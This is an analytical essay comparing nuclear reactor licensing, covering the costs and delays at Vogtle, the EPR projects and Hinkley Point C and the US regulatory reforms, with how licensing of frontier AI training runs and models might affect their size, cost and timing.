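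### Did one-step licensing work?

One-step licensing was meant to prevent a finished plant from standing idle while it waited for permission to operate, and it succeeded at Vogtle. The owners had to show that each unit had passed the tests and inspections listed in its licence. For both units, the regulator gave permission about a week after the owners reported that the list was complete.

Nist and Lopez-Santiago, officials at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, conclude that the agency caused no unnecessary delay during construction either. Reviewers almost always decided on amendments by the date the owners had requested, and builders could sometimes go ahead with a change at their own risk before the final decision. But the average review lengthened from 164 days in 2013 to 250 in 2016, before managers set new targets. These review times also leave out the time engineers spent preparing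 requests. Nist and Lopez-Santiago were judging their own agency's work, and their conclusion leaves open how much delay was necessary.

Requirements introduced before construction may have mattered more. Nucleation Capital blames a rule that made designers protect reactors against large aircraft crashes, and Georgia Power cites licensing delays after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Workers did not pour the first concrete for Unit 3 until March 2013, so these changes, unlike many backfits of the 1970s, affected the plant's design and schedule more than its finished buildings.

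Vogtle's record therefore counts against the idea that a late operating licence was the main problem, because the owners avoided that delay and still ended up with one of the most expensive plants ever built. It is weaker evidence that regulation as a whole was not to blame, since the rules still affected the design, the paperwork and the cost of making changes.

### Did Unit 4 go better than Unit 3?

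Carter and Larsen say that construction time fell by 50% between the two units. They must be measuring only part of the work, because both units took about 10.4 years from first concrete to opening. Unit 4's first concrete was poured in November 2013, eight months after Unit 3's, and Unit 4 opened nine months after Unit 3.

The signs of improvement are clearer near the end. Unit 3 took almost twelve months to go from permission to operate to commercial operation, while Unit 4 took nine. During Unit 3's start-up, engineers found leaks and vibrations that the licence didn't let them repair without changing the reactor's operating state, so the owners had to request urgent amendments. For Unit 4, the owners asked in advance for rules suited to a reactor that had not yet started.

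Inspectors also spent 45% less time directly inspecting the required tests and operating programmes at Unit 4, about 17,200 hours compared with 31,600 at Unit 3. Better workmanship could explain some of this fall, but so could the inspectors' experience and programmes that the two units shared.

Georgia Power's filing gives a single construction cost for Units 3 and 4, so it doesn't show whether Unit 4 was cheaper. The two were also under construction at the same time, so Unit 4's crews could apply lessons from Unit 3 only to the work they had left.

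Tim Echols, one of Georgia's utility regulators, said, "We paid the learning curve for all of America." The country will benefit only if somebody builds more AP1000s before the experienced workers disperse. S&P Global reported in 2024 that Georgia Power's parent company had no immediate plans to build any, and Echols wanted a federal guarantee against overruns before he would vote for another.

### The European EPRs

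French and German companies jointly developed the EPR, a larger reactor of about 1,600 megawatts. Its first site was Olkiluoto in Finland, where the French company Areva and Siemens promised to deliver a complete plant at a fixed price. The Cour des comptes' *La filière EPR* (2025) reports that the reactor began regular production in April 2023, thirteen years late. The builders' costs rose from €2.3 billion to €9.6 billion. As at Vogtle, the vendor could not absorb the losses, which contributed to Areva's break-up.

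The auditors also list Areva's costs by type of work. These figures are in current prices and exclude interest and the turbine, which Siemens supplied.

| Work | Estimate in 2003 | Estimate in 2023 | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation on site | €289 million | €2,038 million | 25% |
| Civil engineering | €274 million | €1,652 million | 20% |
| Testing and start-up | €10 million | €1,282 million | 19% |
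| Engineering | €220 million | €1,404 million | 17% |
| Purchases | €614 million | €1,435 million | 12% |
| Project management | €94 million | €557 million | 7% |

Purchases were the largest item in the original estimate but contributed only an eighth of the increase. Most of the increase came from engineering and work on site, including the tests. This fits the argument that builders struggle most with work they can't move into a factory. It also fits the possibility that the design was unfinished, which would raise engineering costs and disrupt all the later work.

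EDF began Flamanville 3 in Normandy in December 2007. Its estimated construction cost, in 2015 prices and excluding interest, rose from €3.3 billion in 2006 to €13.2 billion in 2022. The Cour des comptes puts the total, including interest and other expenses, at €23.7 billion in 2023 prices. The reactor loaded its first fuel in May 2024, twelve years late.

The construction cost alone is about €8,000 per kilowatt. Chooz, the first plant of the previous French series, cost about €2,200 per kilowatt in 2010 prices, including engineering. Reactor size can't account for that difference, since the EPR is only about 14% larger than the reactors at Chooz. But between the two plants, France also had a long gap in reactor construction, adopted a new design and set up an independent safety regulator.

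EDF's lessons from Flamanville are to simplify the design, stop changing it during construction, involve suppliers earlier and build reactors in pairs. The Cour des comptes also wants a clearer separation between EDF's roles as customer and as engineer, because confusion between them harmed the work there. Having one company do both jobs had looked like a strength of the earlier French programme, but it evidently isn't enough without experienced people and a settled design.

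### Hinkley Point C

EDF is building two more EPRs at Hinkley Point in south-west England. Its estimate, in 2015 prices and without interest, has risen as follows:

| Date | Cost of both reactors | Opening of the first |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | £21.5–22.5 billion | December 2025 |
| January 2021 | £22–23 billion | June 2026 |
| May 2022 | £25–26 billion | June 2027 |
| January 2024 | £31–34 billion | 2030 |

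The 2030 date is the middle of three scenarios ranging from 2029 to 2031. In the worst scenario, the project would cost another £1 billion.

EDF had to adapt the EPR to the British safety regulator's requirements and needed more material than planned, especially steel reinforcement. The Cour des comptes lists both among the causes of extra cost, along with the pandemic. But about two-thirds of the increase since 2019 came in the January 2024 revision, which the auditors link mainly to longer installation times for pipes, cables and equipment, estimated from experience at other EPRs, and to lower expected productivity in civil engineering after Brexit. The British design changes may have added to the installation work, but they don't appear to be the main reason for the latest increase.

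Hinkley also shows how licensing can undermine standardization. EDF's design was already under construction in three countries, but British rules made the company produce another version. Hinkley's estimated cost is roughly €12,000 to €13,000 per kilowatt at the project's exchange rate, compared with about €9,500 for Flamanville on EDF's broader measure of overnight cost. Hinkley is more expensive even though its builders had three earlier sites to learn from.

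Those lessons didn't always reach them. The Cour des comptes reports that confidentiality clauses and intellectual property rights have limited information sharing between EPR projects. Engineers working on the same reactor design can therefore lack access to records of what went wrong with it elsewhere.

### The same designs in China

China built AP1000s at Sanmen and Haiyang and EPRs at Taishan. Comparing them with the Western plants holds unit size nearly constant, but wages, supply chains, safety rules and management all differ.

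| Reactor | Design | First concrete | Commercial operation | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanmen 1, China | AP1000 | April 2009 | September 2018 | 9.4 years |
| Haiyang 1, China | AP1000 | September 2009 | October 2018 | 9.1 years |
| Vogtle 3, United States | AP1000 | March 2013 | July 2023 | 10.4 years |
| Taishan 1, China | EPR | November 2009 | December 2018 | 9.1 years |
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | EPR | August 2005 | April 2023 | 17.7 years |
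| Flamanville 3, France | EPR | December 2007 | December 2024 (grid connection) | 17.0 years |

The AP1000 took only about a year less to build in China than at Vogtle in Georgia, although Liu and colleagues found that China generally builds reactors in nearly half the time of recent Western projects. American amendment procedures and the aircraft rule didn't apply in China, so they probably explain little of the ten years at Vogtle. The new and incomplete design is a more likely cause, since it affected projects in both countries.

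Vogtle and the first Chinese AP1000s differed far more in cost than in lead time. The Chinese AP1000s were more expensive than most of the country's reactors. But even at $5,000 per kilowatt, twice the top of Shangwei Liu's range for current plants, they would have cost less than half as much as Vogtle. Since the lead times were similar, Vogtle must have cost much more per month of construction. Lower Chinese wages, cheaper components and unrecorded state support may all have contributed.

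Electricity prices are only a rough guide to construction costs, but they suggest that the EPR was much cheaper to build at Taishan than at Flamanville. Chinese authorities set a provisional price for Taishan of 435 yuan per megawatt-hour, then about €57. The Cour des comptes calculates that Flamanville would need about €122 per megawatt-hour to earn a 4% return above inflation, assuming it produces 85% of its maximum output. EDF's eventual return on its stake in Taishan is uncertain, so the Chinese price may not cover all the costs.

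Unit size does not explain the differences between these projects well. Reactors of the same size had very different costs, and in China the EPR took no longer to build than an AP1000 with two-thirds of its output. According to Power Magazine, Westinghouse dropped the smaller AP600 in favour of the AP1000 to gain economies of scale. A smaller reactor might have been easier to finish, but no Western utility built an AP600 that could be compared with the AP1000.

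The customization explanation is harder to judge, because few of these builders had a finished plant to copy. All four American AP1000s were under way before any AP1000 was finished, and Olkiluoto, Flamanville and Taishan overlapped in the same way. These projects show that a standard design does not protect against the cost of being first. Sharing a design also carries a risk, because a flaw in it can affect every plant that uses it. Taishan 1 shut down for a year from July 2021 because of damaged fuel, and the Cour des comptes reports that a general flaw in the design of the reactor vessel may have contributed.

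France is planning a better trial of standardization, with six reactors of a simplified design called the EPR2, built in three pairs. Reviewers found in 2023 that three of the buildings weren't ready for detailed design, and EDF postponed pouring the first concrete instead of starting with unfinished drawings. EDF estimated at the end of that year that the second pair would cost 23% less than the first, and the third 7% less than the second. The older French fleet showed the same pattern of one large saving. But the estimate for all six had risen by 30% in under two years, to €67.4 billion in 2020 prices, before construction of the reactors began.

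## Can licensing itself make units larger?

One claim is that licensing made large reactors more expensive, because they took years to build and the rules changed in the meantime. The American record of the 1970s gives this some support. Another claim is that licensing made reactors large to begin with, because an owner can spread the cost of a licence over more kilowatts. This doesn't explain why reactors grew, but it may help explain why they stayed large.

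### Reactors grew before the rules tightened

American utilities chose gigawatt reactors before the main tightening of licensing rules. In the early 1960s the biggest American reactors produced a couple of hundred megawatts. In 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority ordered reactors of over 1,000 megawatts for Browns Ferry in Alabama. Licensing was still quick then, with an average wait for a construction permit of 13 months, compared with 37 months in 1970 (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, 2026). The Atomic Energy Commission published its first regulatory guide in November 1970, and the Calvert Cliffs ruling came in 1971.

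They expected economies of scale. Coal plants and French reactors grew for the same reason, without an independent nuclear regulator.

The rush of orders may have slowed licensing. According to Longstreth and colleagues, the commission's licensing and inspection caseload grew sixfold in the 1960s while its staff grew by only half, so each employee had about four times as much work. From 1973, the commission limited size directly by declining for several years to license reactors that produced more than 3,800 megawatts of heat, or roughly 1,300 megawatts of electricity.

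This chronology doesn't rule out a later effect of licensing on unit size. Once licensing had become slow and expensive, a utility that wanted a 300-megawatt reactor might have faced nearly the same hearings and safety reports as one that wanted 1,100 megawatts. Whether that was enough to deter it from choosing the smaller reactor depends on how much licensing cost.

### How a fixed cost favours size

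Suppose that an owner pays *F* for approval of each reactor, whatever its size. *S* is the reactor's capacity in kilowatts, and *m* is the penalty for size, meaning the amount that each extra kilowatt of capacity adds to construction cost per kilowatt. The part of the cost per kilowatt that depends on size is then:

$$c = \frac{F}{S} + mS$$

As *S* grows, the first term falls and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −*F*/*S*² + *m*, to zero gives the cheapest size:

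$$S^* = \sqrt{F/m}$$

Quadrupling *F* therefore doubles the cheapest size. The table uses an approval cost of $500 million and a made-up size penalty of $2 per kilowatt for each megawatt of capacity.

| Reactor size | Approval cost per kW | Size penalty per kW | Total per kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | $10,000 | $100 | $10,100 |
| 300 MW | $1,667 | $600 | $2,267 |
| 500 MW | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
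| 1,100 MW | $455 | $2,200 | $2,655 |

Here a 500-megawatt reactor is cheapest per kilowatt. If approval cost $50 million instead, the cheapest size would be about 160 megawatts. Cost per kilowatt changes slowly around the cheapest size, so a 300-megawatt reactor costs only $267 more per kilowatt than a 500-megawatt one. A fixed approval cost rules out very small reactors but has much less influence on the choice between medium and large ones.

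The model also assumes that larger reactors cost more per kilowatt to build, but statistical studies disagree about whether they do. If *m* is zero or negative, the cheapest reactor per kilowatt is the largest one that anybody can build, and cutting the cost of approval won't change that. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had certified Westinghouse's AP600 in 1999, so that approval was already paid for, but Westinghouse still chose the larger AP1000 and sought a new approval for it.

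### Approval for each unit or for each design

The effect of *F* depends on whether the regulator approves a design once or approves every reactor separately. Suppose a company expects to sell 5 gigawatts of reactors. It could pay $500 million once to have the design approved, or $50 million for every reactor.

| Approval | Five 1,000-MW reactors | One hundred 50-MW reactors |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million for the design | $100 per kW | $100 per kW |
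| $50 million for each unit | $50 per kW | $1,000 per kW |

If each unit needs its own approval, the small reactors cost twenty times as much per kilowatt to license as the large ones. If only the design needs approval, both sizes cost the same per kilowatt, because the company spreads the cost over all the capacity it sells. That cost per kilowatt falls as the company sells more copies of a design. Splitting the same sales between two designs would double it to $200.

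Design approval favors larger units unless the company can count on those sales. A start-up has to spend the $500 million before it has sold anything. If it then sells only one 50-megawatt reactor, approval will have cost $10,000 per kilowatt, so a company unsure of its orders still has a reason to choose a larger unit.

American licensing combines approval of a design with review of each project. *Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101* (White and Lutz, 2024) describes two main routes, the two-step process used in the 1970s and the combined licence used for Vogtle. A combined licence can rely on a certified design. But every new project still needs its own design, siting and licensing work, according to genathekernel's newsletter article *NRC Part 57*.

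### What an American licence costs

NuScale is the usual example of an expensive design approval. The company said in 2020 that it had spent over $500 million and two million hours of labour on the information for its certification application. The design was for a 50-megawatt module, with twelve modules to a plant. $500 million is $10,000 per kilowatt when spread over one module, $833 over a whole plant and $83 over ten plants. Much of the money went on engineering and tests that any careful company would need, so licensing added only part of this cost. NuScale later raised the module's output to 77 megawatts, which required a second approval.

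Pielke estimates that an applicant for a combined licence pays $50–100 million in regulatory fees before construction begins. For a plant with two 1,100-megawatt reactors, that is $23–45 per kilowatt. The same fees would be $167–333 per kilowatt for a single 300-megawatt reactor and $1,000–2,000 per kilowatt for a single 50-megawatt one.

These fees alone probably don't explain why utilities prefer large reactors. Suppose a 1,100-megawatt reactor costs $5,000 per kilowatt and each doubling of size cuts the cost per kilowatt by 13%, as Komanoff estimated. A 300-megawatt version would then cost about $1,500 more per kilowatt to build, while a $100 million licence for each reactor would add only about $240 per kilowatt to that difference. Approval would have to cost several hundred million dollars per reactor to add as much as the lost economies of scale do.

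Other licensing costs grow with the size of the plant, so they don't favour large or small units. Pielke cites a 2010 study by the commission's staff, which found that quality-assurance rules add 15–25% to construction costs. He also calculates that, at 7% interest, an extra year of review costs $700 million on a $10 billion project. That figure is too high for a review before construction, when the owner has borrowed little of the $10 billion.

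Guards and operators may matter more than fees, because an owner pays them every year. Suppose the rules required every plant to employ 100 of them at $150,000 each a year. A 1,100-megawatt reactor that ran 90% of the time would spend about 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour on them, and a 50-megawatt reactor 3.8 cents. According to industry figures Pielke quotes, the total cost of generating power at existing American reactors averaged 3.4 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024. A small reactor could hardly compete under such a rule, even if its licence were free.

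Annual fees work the same way. A flat fee of $5 million a year would come to about $5 per kilowatt at the large reactor and $100 at the small one. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Pathways for New Nuclear Development* (2025), Marcus Nichol of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, listed annual fees that scale with reactor size and work on security rules among the important recent changes. Mark Shaver of NuScale described a less visible burden. His company had to work out the purpose of each rule written for large reactors and then decide how it applied to a small one.

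### Reforms since 2024

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 reduced the hourly rate that the commission charges applicants for advanced reactors. According to Longstreth and colleagues, the rate for 2025 was $148 per staff hour, less than half the normal rate. At that rate, a 100,000-hour review would cost $14.8 million, or $13 per kilowatt for an 1,100-megawatt reactor and $296 per kilowatt for a 50-megawatt one. The discount lowers *F*, but the fee per kilowatt is still far higher for small reactors unless their reviews take fewer hours.

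The act also required the commission to regulate efficiently and not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. Joslin, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Nuclear power's new rule book*, expect courts to read "efficient" as requiring the benefits of a rule to justify its costs. That could help small reactors, since a safeguard worth its cost at a gigawatt plant may not be worth it at a one-megawatt plant with far less radioactive material.

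Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, requires licensing decisions within 18 months and a "wholesale revision" of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules. More than 25 rulemakings followed. Ho Nieh, the commission's chairman, said the work would continue well into 2027 (Murphy 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

One of the proposals, Part 57, which the commission announced in April 2026, comes close to approval per design. A developer could request approval for a whole fleet of identical reactors, and reviews could take six months to a year, according to POWER Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57*. One operator might also run many reactors remotely, which would address the staffing problem.

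Part 57 would also favour small units directly. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026) gives the two main conditions for using it. An accident must not expose anyone at the site boundary to more than 1 rem of radiation, and the reactor must hold no more than 10 tonnes of fuel. A developer whose design slightly exceeded either limit would have good reason to shrink it.

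Larger reactors benefit less from repeating a design. The commission's new hearing rule, published on 3 November 2026, puts most applications for new designs on an 18-month track, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Designs already built and operated can use a 12-month track. Each copy would still go through its own review, so much of the cost per unit would remain.

Other changes apply to reactors of any size. Part 53, which the commission approved in March 2026, is a voluntary route for advanced reactors that relies more on risk estimates, as Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear*. A 553-page proposal followed in July, with 17 measures on topics such as siting and quality assurance. POWER Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that Nieh hoped to give the commissioners a final version around the end of the year.

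It will be hard to tell from the reforms' results whether licensing had been keeping reactors large, because the reforms change many things at once and coincide with a surge in electricity demand from data centres. The government is also promoting large reactors. When Trump signed the orders, he said he wanted "the very, very big, the biggest" plants too, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*.

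### Worries about safety and independence

Critics fear that the commission is losing the independence that gives its approval value. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, argued in September 2026 that Trump's orders had compromised that independence, partly because the commission must now submit rule changes to the White House. Nieh rejected this, telling Murphy that the commission still makes its own regulatory decisions. Longstreth and colleagues support faster licensing but object that White House review stops the commission from sharing draft rules with the public, who then have only 30 days to comment on the formal proposal.

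Staffing is a more immediate problem. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most experienced people and that interns and fellows would replace them, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. Approving a design once for many copies makes this more serious, because any mistake reviewers miss would be in every copy.

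The rule FedScoop describes, which the commission completed in October 2026, lets applicants use test data from reactors that the Department of Energy or the military has already authorized. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that some of the data might be classified and that those departments accept different levels of risk. The commission replied that it would still review each application independently.

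In November the commission also narrowed the work of its outside safety experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee would concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues from February 2027, unless the commission receives significant objections. The example of Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor near Detroit, supports keeping those reviews. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission let construction begin although the committee had found too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely. Two of its 103 fuel assemblies later melted, though no radiation escaped.

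Joslin and colleagues think both sides overstate their case. They think a less independent regulator doesn't inevitably lead to accidents, since some agencies under direct presidential control have good safety records. But they also think the record of existing reactors is weak evidence about new designs with little operating experience.

The reforms could also fail to meet their own goals if they don't last. Executive Order 14300 directed the commission to limit design changes during construction, but Pielke notes that Congress hasn't put those limits into law, so a later administration could remove them.

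### What companies have built so far

Seven small American reactors reached criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, between the start of 2026 and 22 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026). Five belonged to companies in Department of Energy programmes, and the other two were experiments at a federal research centre in Nevada. None of the five companies needed a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, because the department authorized their reactors itself.

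Some of them were built very quickly. Aalo Atomics started its reactor in Idaho on 4 July, within about ten months of breaking ground. But this was a test at essentially zero power (Department of Energy, 2026), and the company's commercial plants will still need the commission's approval (POWER Magazine, *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL*, 2026). Valar Atomics went further and powered a computer chip with its reactor on 1 July, according to genathekernel's *The Race to Criticality* (2026).

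These projects suggest that companies can build and start very small reactors quickly when approval is quick. They don't show what commercial electricity from such reactors would cost. They also don't show that easier approval led anyone to choose a smaller unit, because the purpose of the programmes was to build small test reactors.

The commission has also become faster at reviewing some commercial projects. Longstreth and colleagues report that it finished its technical review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule and 11% under budget. TerraPower applied before the 2025 order. The newest rules are too recent to have produced a commercial plant. Part 57 is still a proposal, and an 18-month review that began on the day the commissioners approved Part 53 would end in September 2027.

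## Could licensing frontier AI have the same effect?

As of December 2026, none of the main American or European AI laws required developers to get approval before training a model, so nobody can observe how such a licence would change the size or cost of training runs. The alternative is to ask whether each way licensing affected reactors would also apply to AI. That means assuming figures for the cost and length of a review, since no developer has been through one.

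### What a licence would apply to

A licence could apply to a training run (the computation that produces or substantially improves a model), the finished model, the data centre or the developer, all of which are already large.

Many laws and bills define a large training run as one that uses more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. If a chip performs 400 trillion operations a second in practice, a run of that size needs about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million, not counting salaries and failed experiments. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that xAI spent far more, about $490 million, training Grok 4 in 2025.

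A finished model costs very little to copy, so one model can serve hundreds of millions of people. Epoch AI estimates that the largest operating data centre used about 946 megawatts in September 2026, which is most of the output of a large reactor. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, published by Common Dreams, cites reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion.

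Reactors also got larger before the rules tightened. If training runs keep growing after licensing begins, that growth alone won't show that licensing caused it.

### The rules in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A developer must notify the Commission when a model passes $10^{25}$ operations, but it doesn't have to wait for permission.

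So far the Commission's AI Office has mostly asked for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

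New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a filing requirement that looks more like a licence but doesn't let the regulator refuse a training run. The section *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

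The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. It places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a safety framework and report on each new model by the day they deploy it. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, they must also send the state quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

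Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, the Illinois law has similar requirements and adds independent audits. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but not to get approval.

Federal arrangements are voluntary. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that lets developers choose whether to share models with the government before release. On 29 September, six AI and chip companies signed a legally non-binding accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors.

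Under all these rules, a developer can begin a training run without approval. It can also release a model without approval, although the European Commission can intervene.

### Licensing proposals since 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) made one of the first detailed cases for licensing. Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and suggested that governments might also require a licence to deploy a frontier model, or even to develop one. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, and warned that applying it to the models of 2023 could burden developers more than the danger justified.

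In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Their 2025 bill would have the Department of Energy test models instead. According to the text on congress.wiki, the bill would bar anyone from deploying an advanced system without complying with the department's evaluation programme, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. Congress Docket lists the threshold for an advanced system as $10^{26}$ operations.

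The most sweeping bill of 2026 is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Accounts differ on what would happen after the pause. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes federal approval before deployment. Wilkins reads the bill as creating permits for any work on advanced AI (*Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, 2026). In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar promise "model review processes", which could mean either.

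Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a framework, not yet a bill, for licensing AI companies. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and a smaller one would need one from a new authority. Charters would last ten years, and high-risk systems would need separate approval before release.

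Other proposals let developers proceed unless the government steps in. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend development that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators have also drafted a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models.

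Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each large developer. Only the department could act against a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

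| Proposal | What it covers | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced models, perhaps also training runs | Before deployment, perhaps before training |
| National AI Charter Act (Jayapal) | Developers and high-risk systems | Charter every ten years, and before each high-risk release |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers and their models | None, but the government could suspend work |
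| Anthropic's draft bill | Large developers and their models | None, but a court could halt a model |

Two proposals from AI companies come closer to supervising training. OpenAI has proposed safety cases for training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. It would amount to a licence if a regulator had to accept it before the run began. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so.

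Congress could take up some of these ideas in 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. But Trump, who can veto their bills, has resisted calls for more government oversight.

### A fixed approval cost

Suppose that approval costs $10 million for each training run, whatever its size, and that a developer has $1 billion to spend on runs.

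| Cost of one run | Approval as a share of the run | Runs for $1 billion | Total cost of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 100% | 100 | $1 billion |
| $100 million | 10% | 10 | $100 million |
| $1 billion | 1% | 1 | $10 million |

If each approval cost $10 million, replacing ten $100 million runs with a single $1 billion run would save $90 million, or 9% of the budget. That could decide a close choice in favour of the larger run, much as a fixed licensing cost for each reactor can favour large reactors. The effect nearly disappears for the largest runs. Doubling a run from $1 billion to $2 billion would lower the approval cost from 1% to 0.5% of the budget, and few developers would spend another $1 billion for that reason.

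A fixed cost would therefore discourage small runs much more than it would encourage developers to make the biggest ones bigger. Developers test ideas in small runs before they commit to a large one, so they would try fewer ideas if every experiment needed approval.

Licensing the developer instead of each run removes the reason to combine runs, since the company pays once however it divides its work. But a flat fee favours large companies. A $10 million charter would take 2% of a year's revenue at a company earning $500 million and 0.02% at one earning $50 billion. New York avoids some of this advantage by splitting its regulator's costs among large developers pro rata. If the shares are proportional to revenue, the charge won't favour the biggest developers.

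Approving a model resembles approving a reactor design in that one approval can cover many copies, but each copy of a model costs almost nothing to make. A developer that paid $10 million for approval and then served 100 million people would have spent ten cents per person. A reactor vendor can spread its approval costs only by building more reactors.

### A six-month review

Delay would probably matter more than fees. Epoch AI found in 2026 that the leading model stayed in the lead for a median of about seven weeks. A six-month review would last nearly four times as long, so if only one developer had to wait, the leading model might change three or four times before that developer released its own.

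If licensing delayed every developer's models by six months, customers would get each model later, but the order of release would stay the same. Competitive damage would come from uneven treatment, for example if one developer's review took three months and another's took nine, or if rivals abroad needed no approval.

Delay also costs an AI developer money in a different way. The owner of a finished but idle reactor mainly paid interest and lost electricity sales. Six months' interest at 7% on a $1 billion training run is only $35 million, but the model loses value while its release is delayed, because competitors soon offer the same abilities for less. If the price of a given ability fell tenfold a year, a model delayed for six months would sell for about a third of its original price.

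A slow review could also make models larger. Suppose a developer would otherwise release an improved model every seven weeks, or about seven a year. If each needed a six-month review and the regulator took one at a time, the developer could release only two a year. It would then have good reason to combine its improvements into fewer, bigger submissions. This is an inference, but slow review seems likelier than the approval fee to lead to larger units.

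The strength of the effect would depend on how the regulator treats updates. The Vogtle plant had to match its approved design, and its owners filed nearly 200 amendment requests. If AI developers could make limited changes to an approved model without a new review, they would have much less reason to bundle changes. A version of this problem already exists under New York's law, which requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model and requires each developer to define that term in its framework.

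A shortage of staff could make reviews long even if nobody intended it. The Atomic Energy Commission's reviews slowed in the 1960s as its caseload outgrew its staff. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If one full review occupied 12 people for six months, a unit of that size could complete six a year.

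The cost also depends on when approval comes. A licence to deploy would come after the developer had paid for training, just as the operating licences of the 1970s came after the reactor was built. A licence to train would come before most of the spending on the run, but the developer might already be paying for the computers. Common Dreams cites a report that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over ten years, or about $1 billion a week, and can't cancel about 80% of it. Even so, a developer waiting for permission could use its chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments, whereas the owner of an unlicensed reactor had no other use for it.

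### Rules that change partway through

In one large sample, American reactors took an average of nine years to build, while a training run usually takes months. The rules are therefore much less likely to change during a training run than while a reactor was being built.

However, AI rules have changed quickly. New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act before it took effect, replacing a definition of large developers based on computing power with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Lau and colleagues report that U.S. Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The Sanders–Casar bill would let the head of the new department keep adjusting the definition of "advanced" AI, according to Wilkins. A company that plans its computing several years ahead could therefore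 face several versions of the rules, even if the rules didn't change during any single training run.

The closest equivalent to a backfit would be a new safety requirement for a model that a developer had already trained. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a training run, and the regulator then requires that models not help anyone make a biological weapon. The developer might add a filter and some further training for $5 million, or 0.5% of the run's cost. It could then install the same fix on every copy it operates. A utility, by contrast, has to send workers to each plant, where they may first have to tear out cable or concrete.

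Some requirements would cost far more. If the regulator instead ruled that the model must not have been trained on certain biology papers, the developer might have to repeat the training run and spend the $1 billion again. So the lack of physical rework makes most changes cheaper, but not all. And if the developer had published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, it couldn't force people who had downloaded them to apply the fix.

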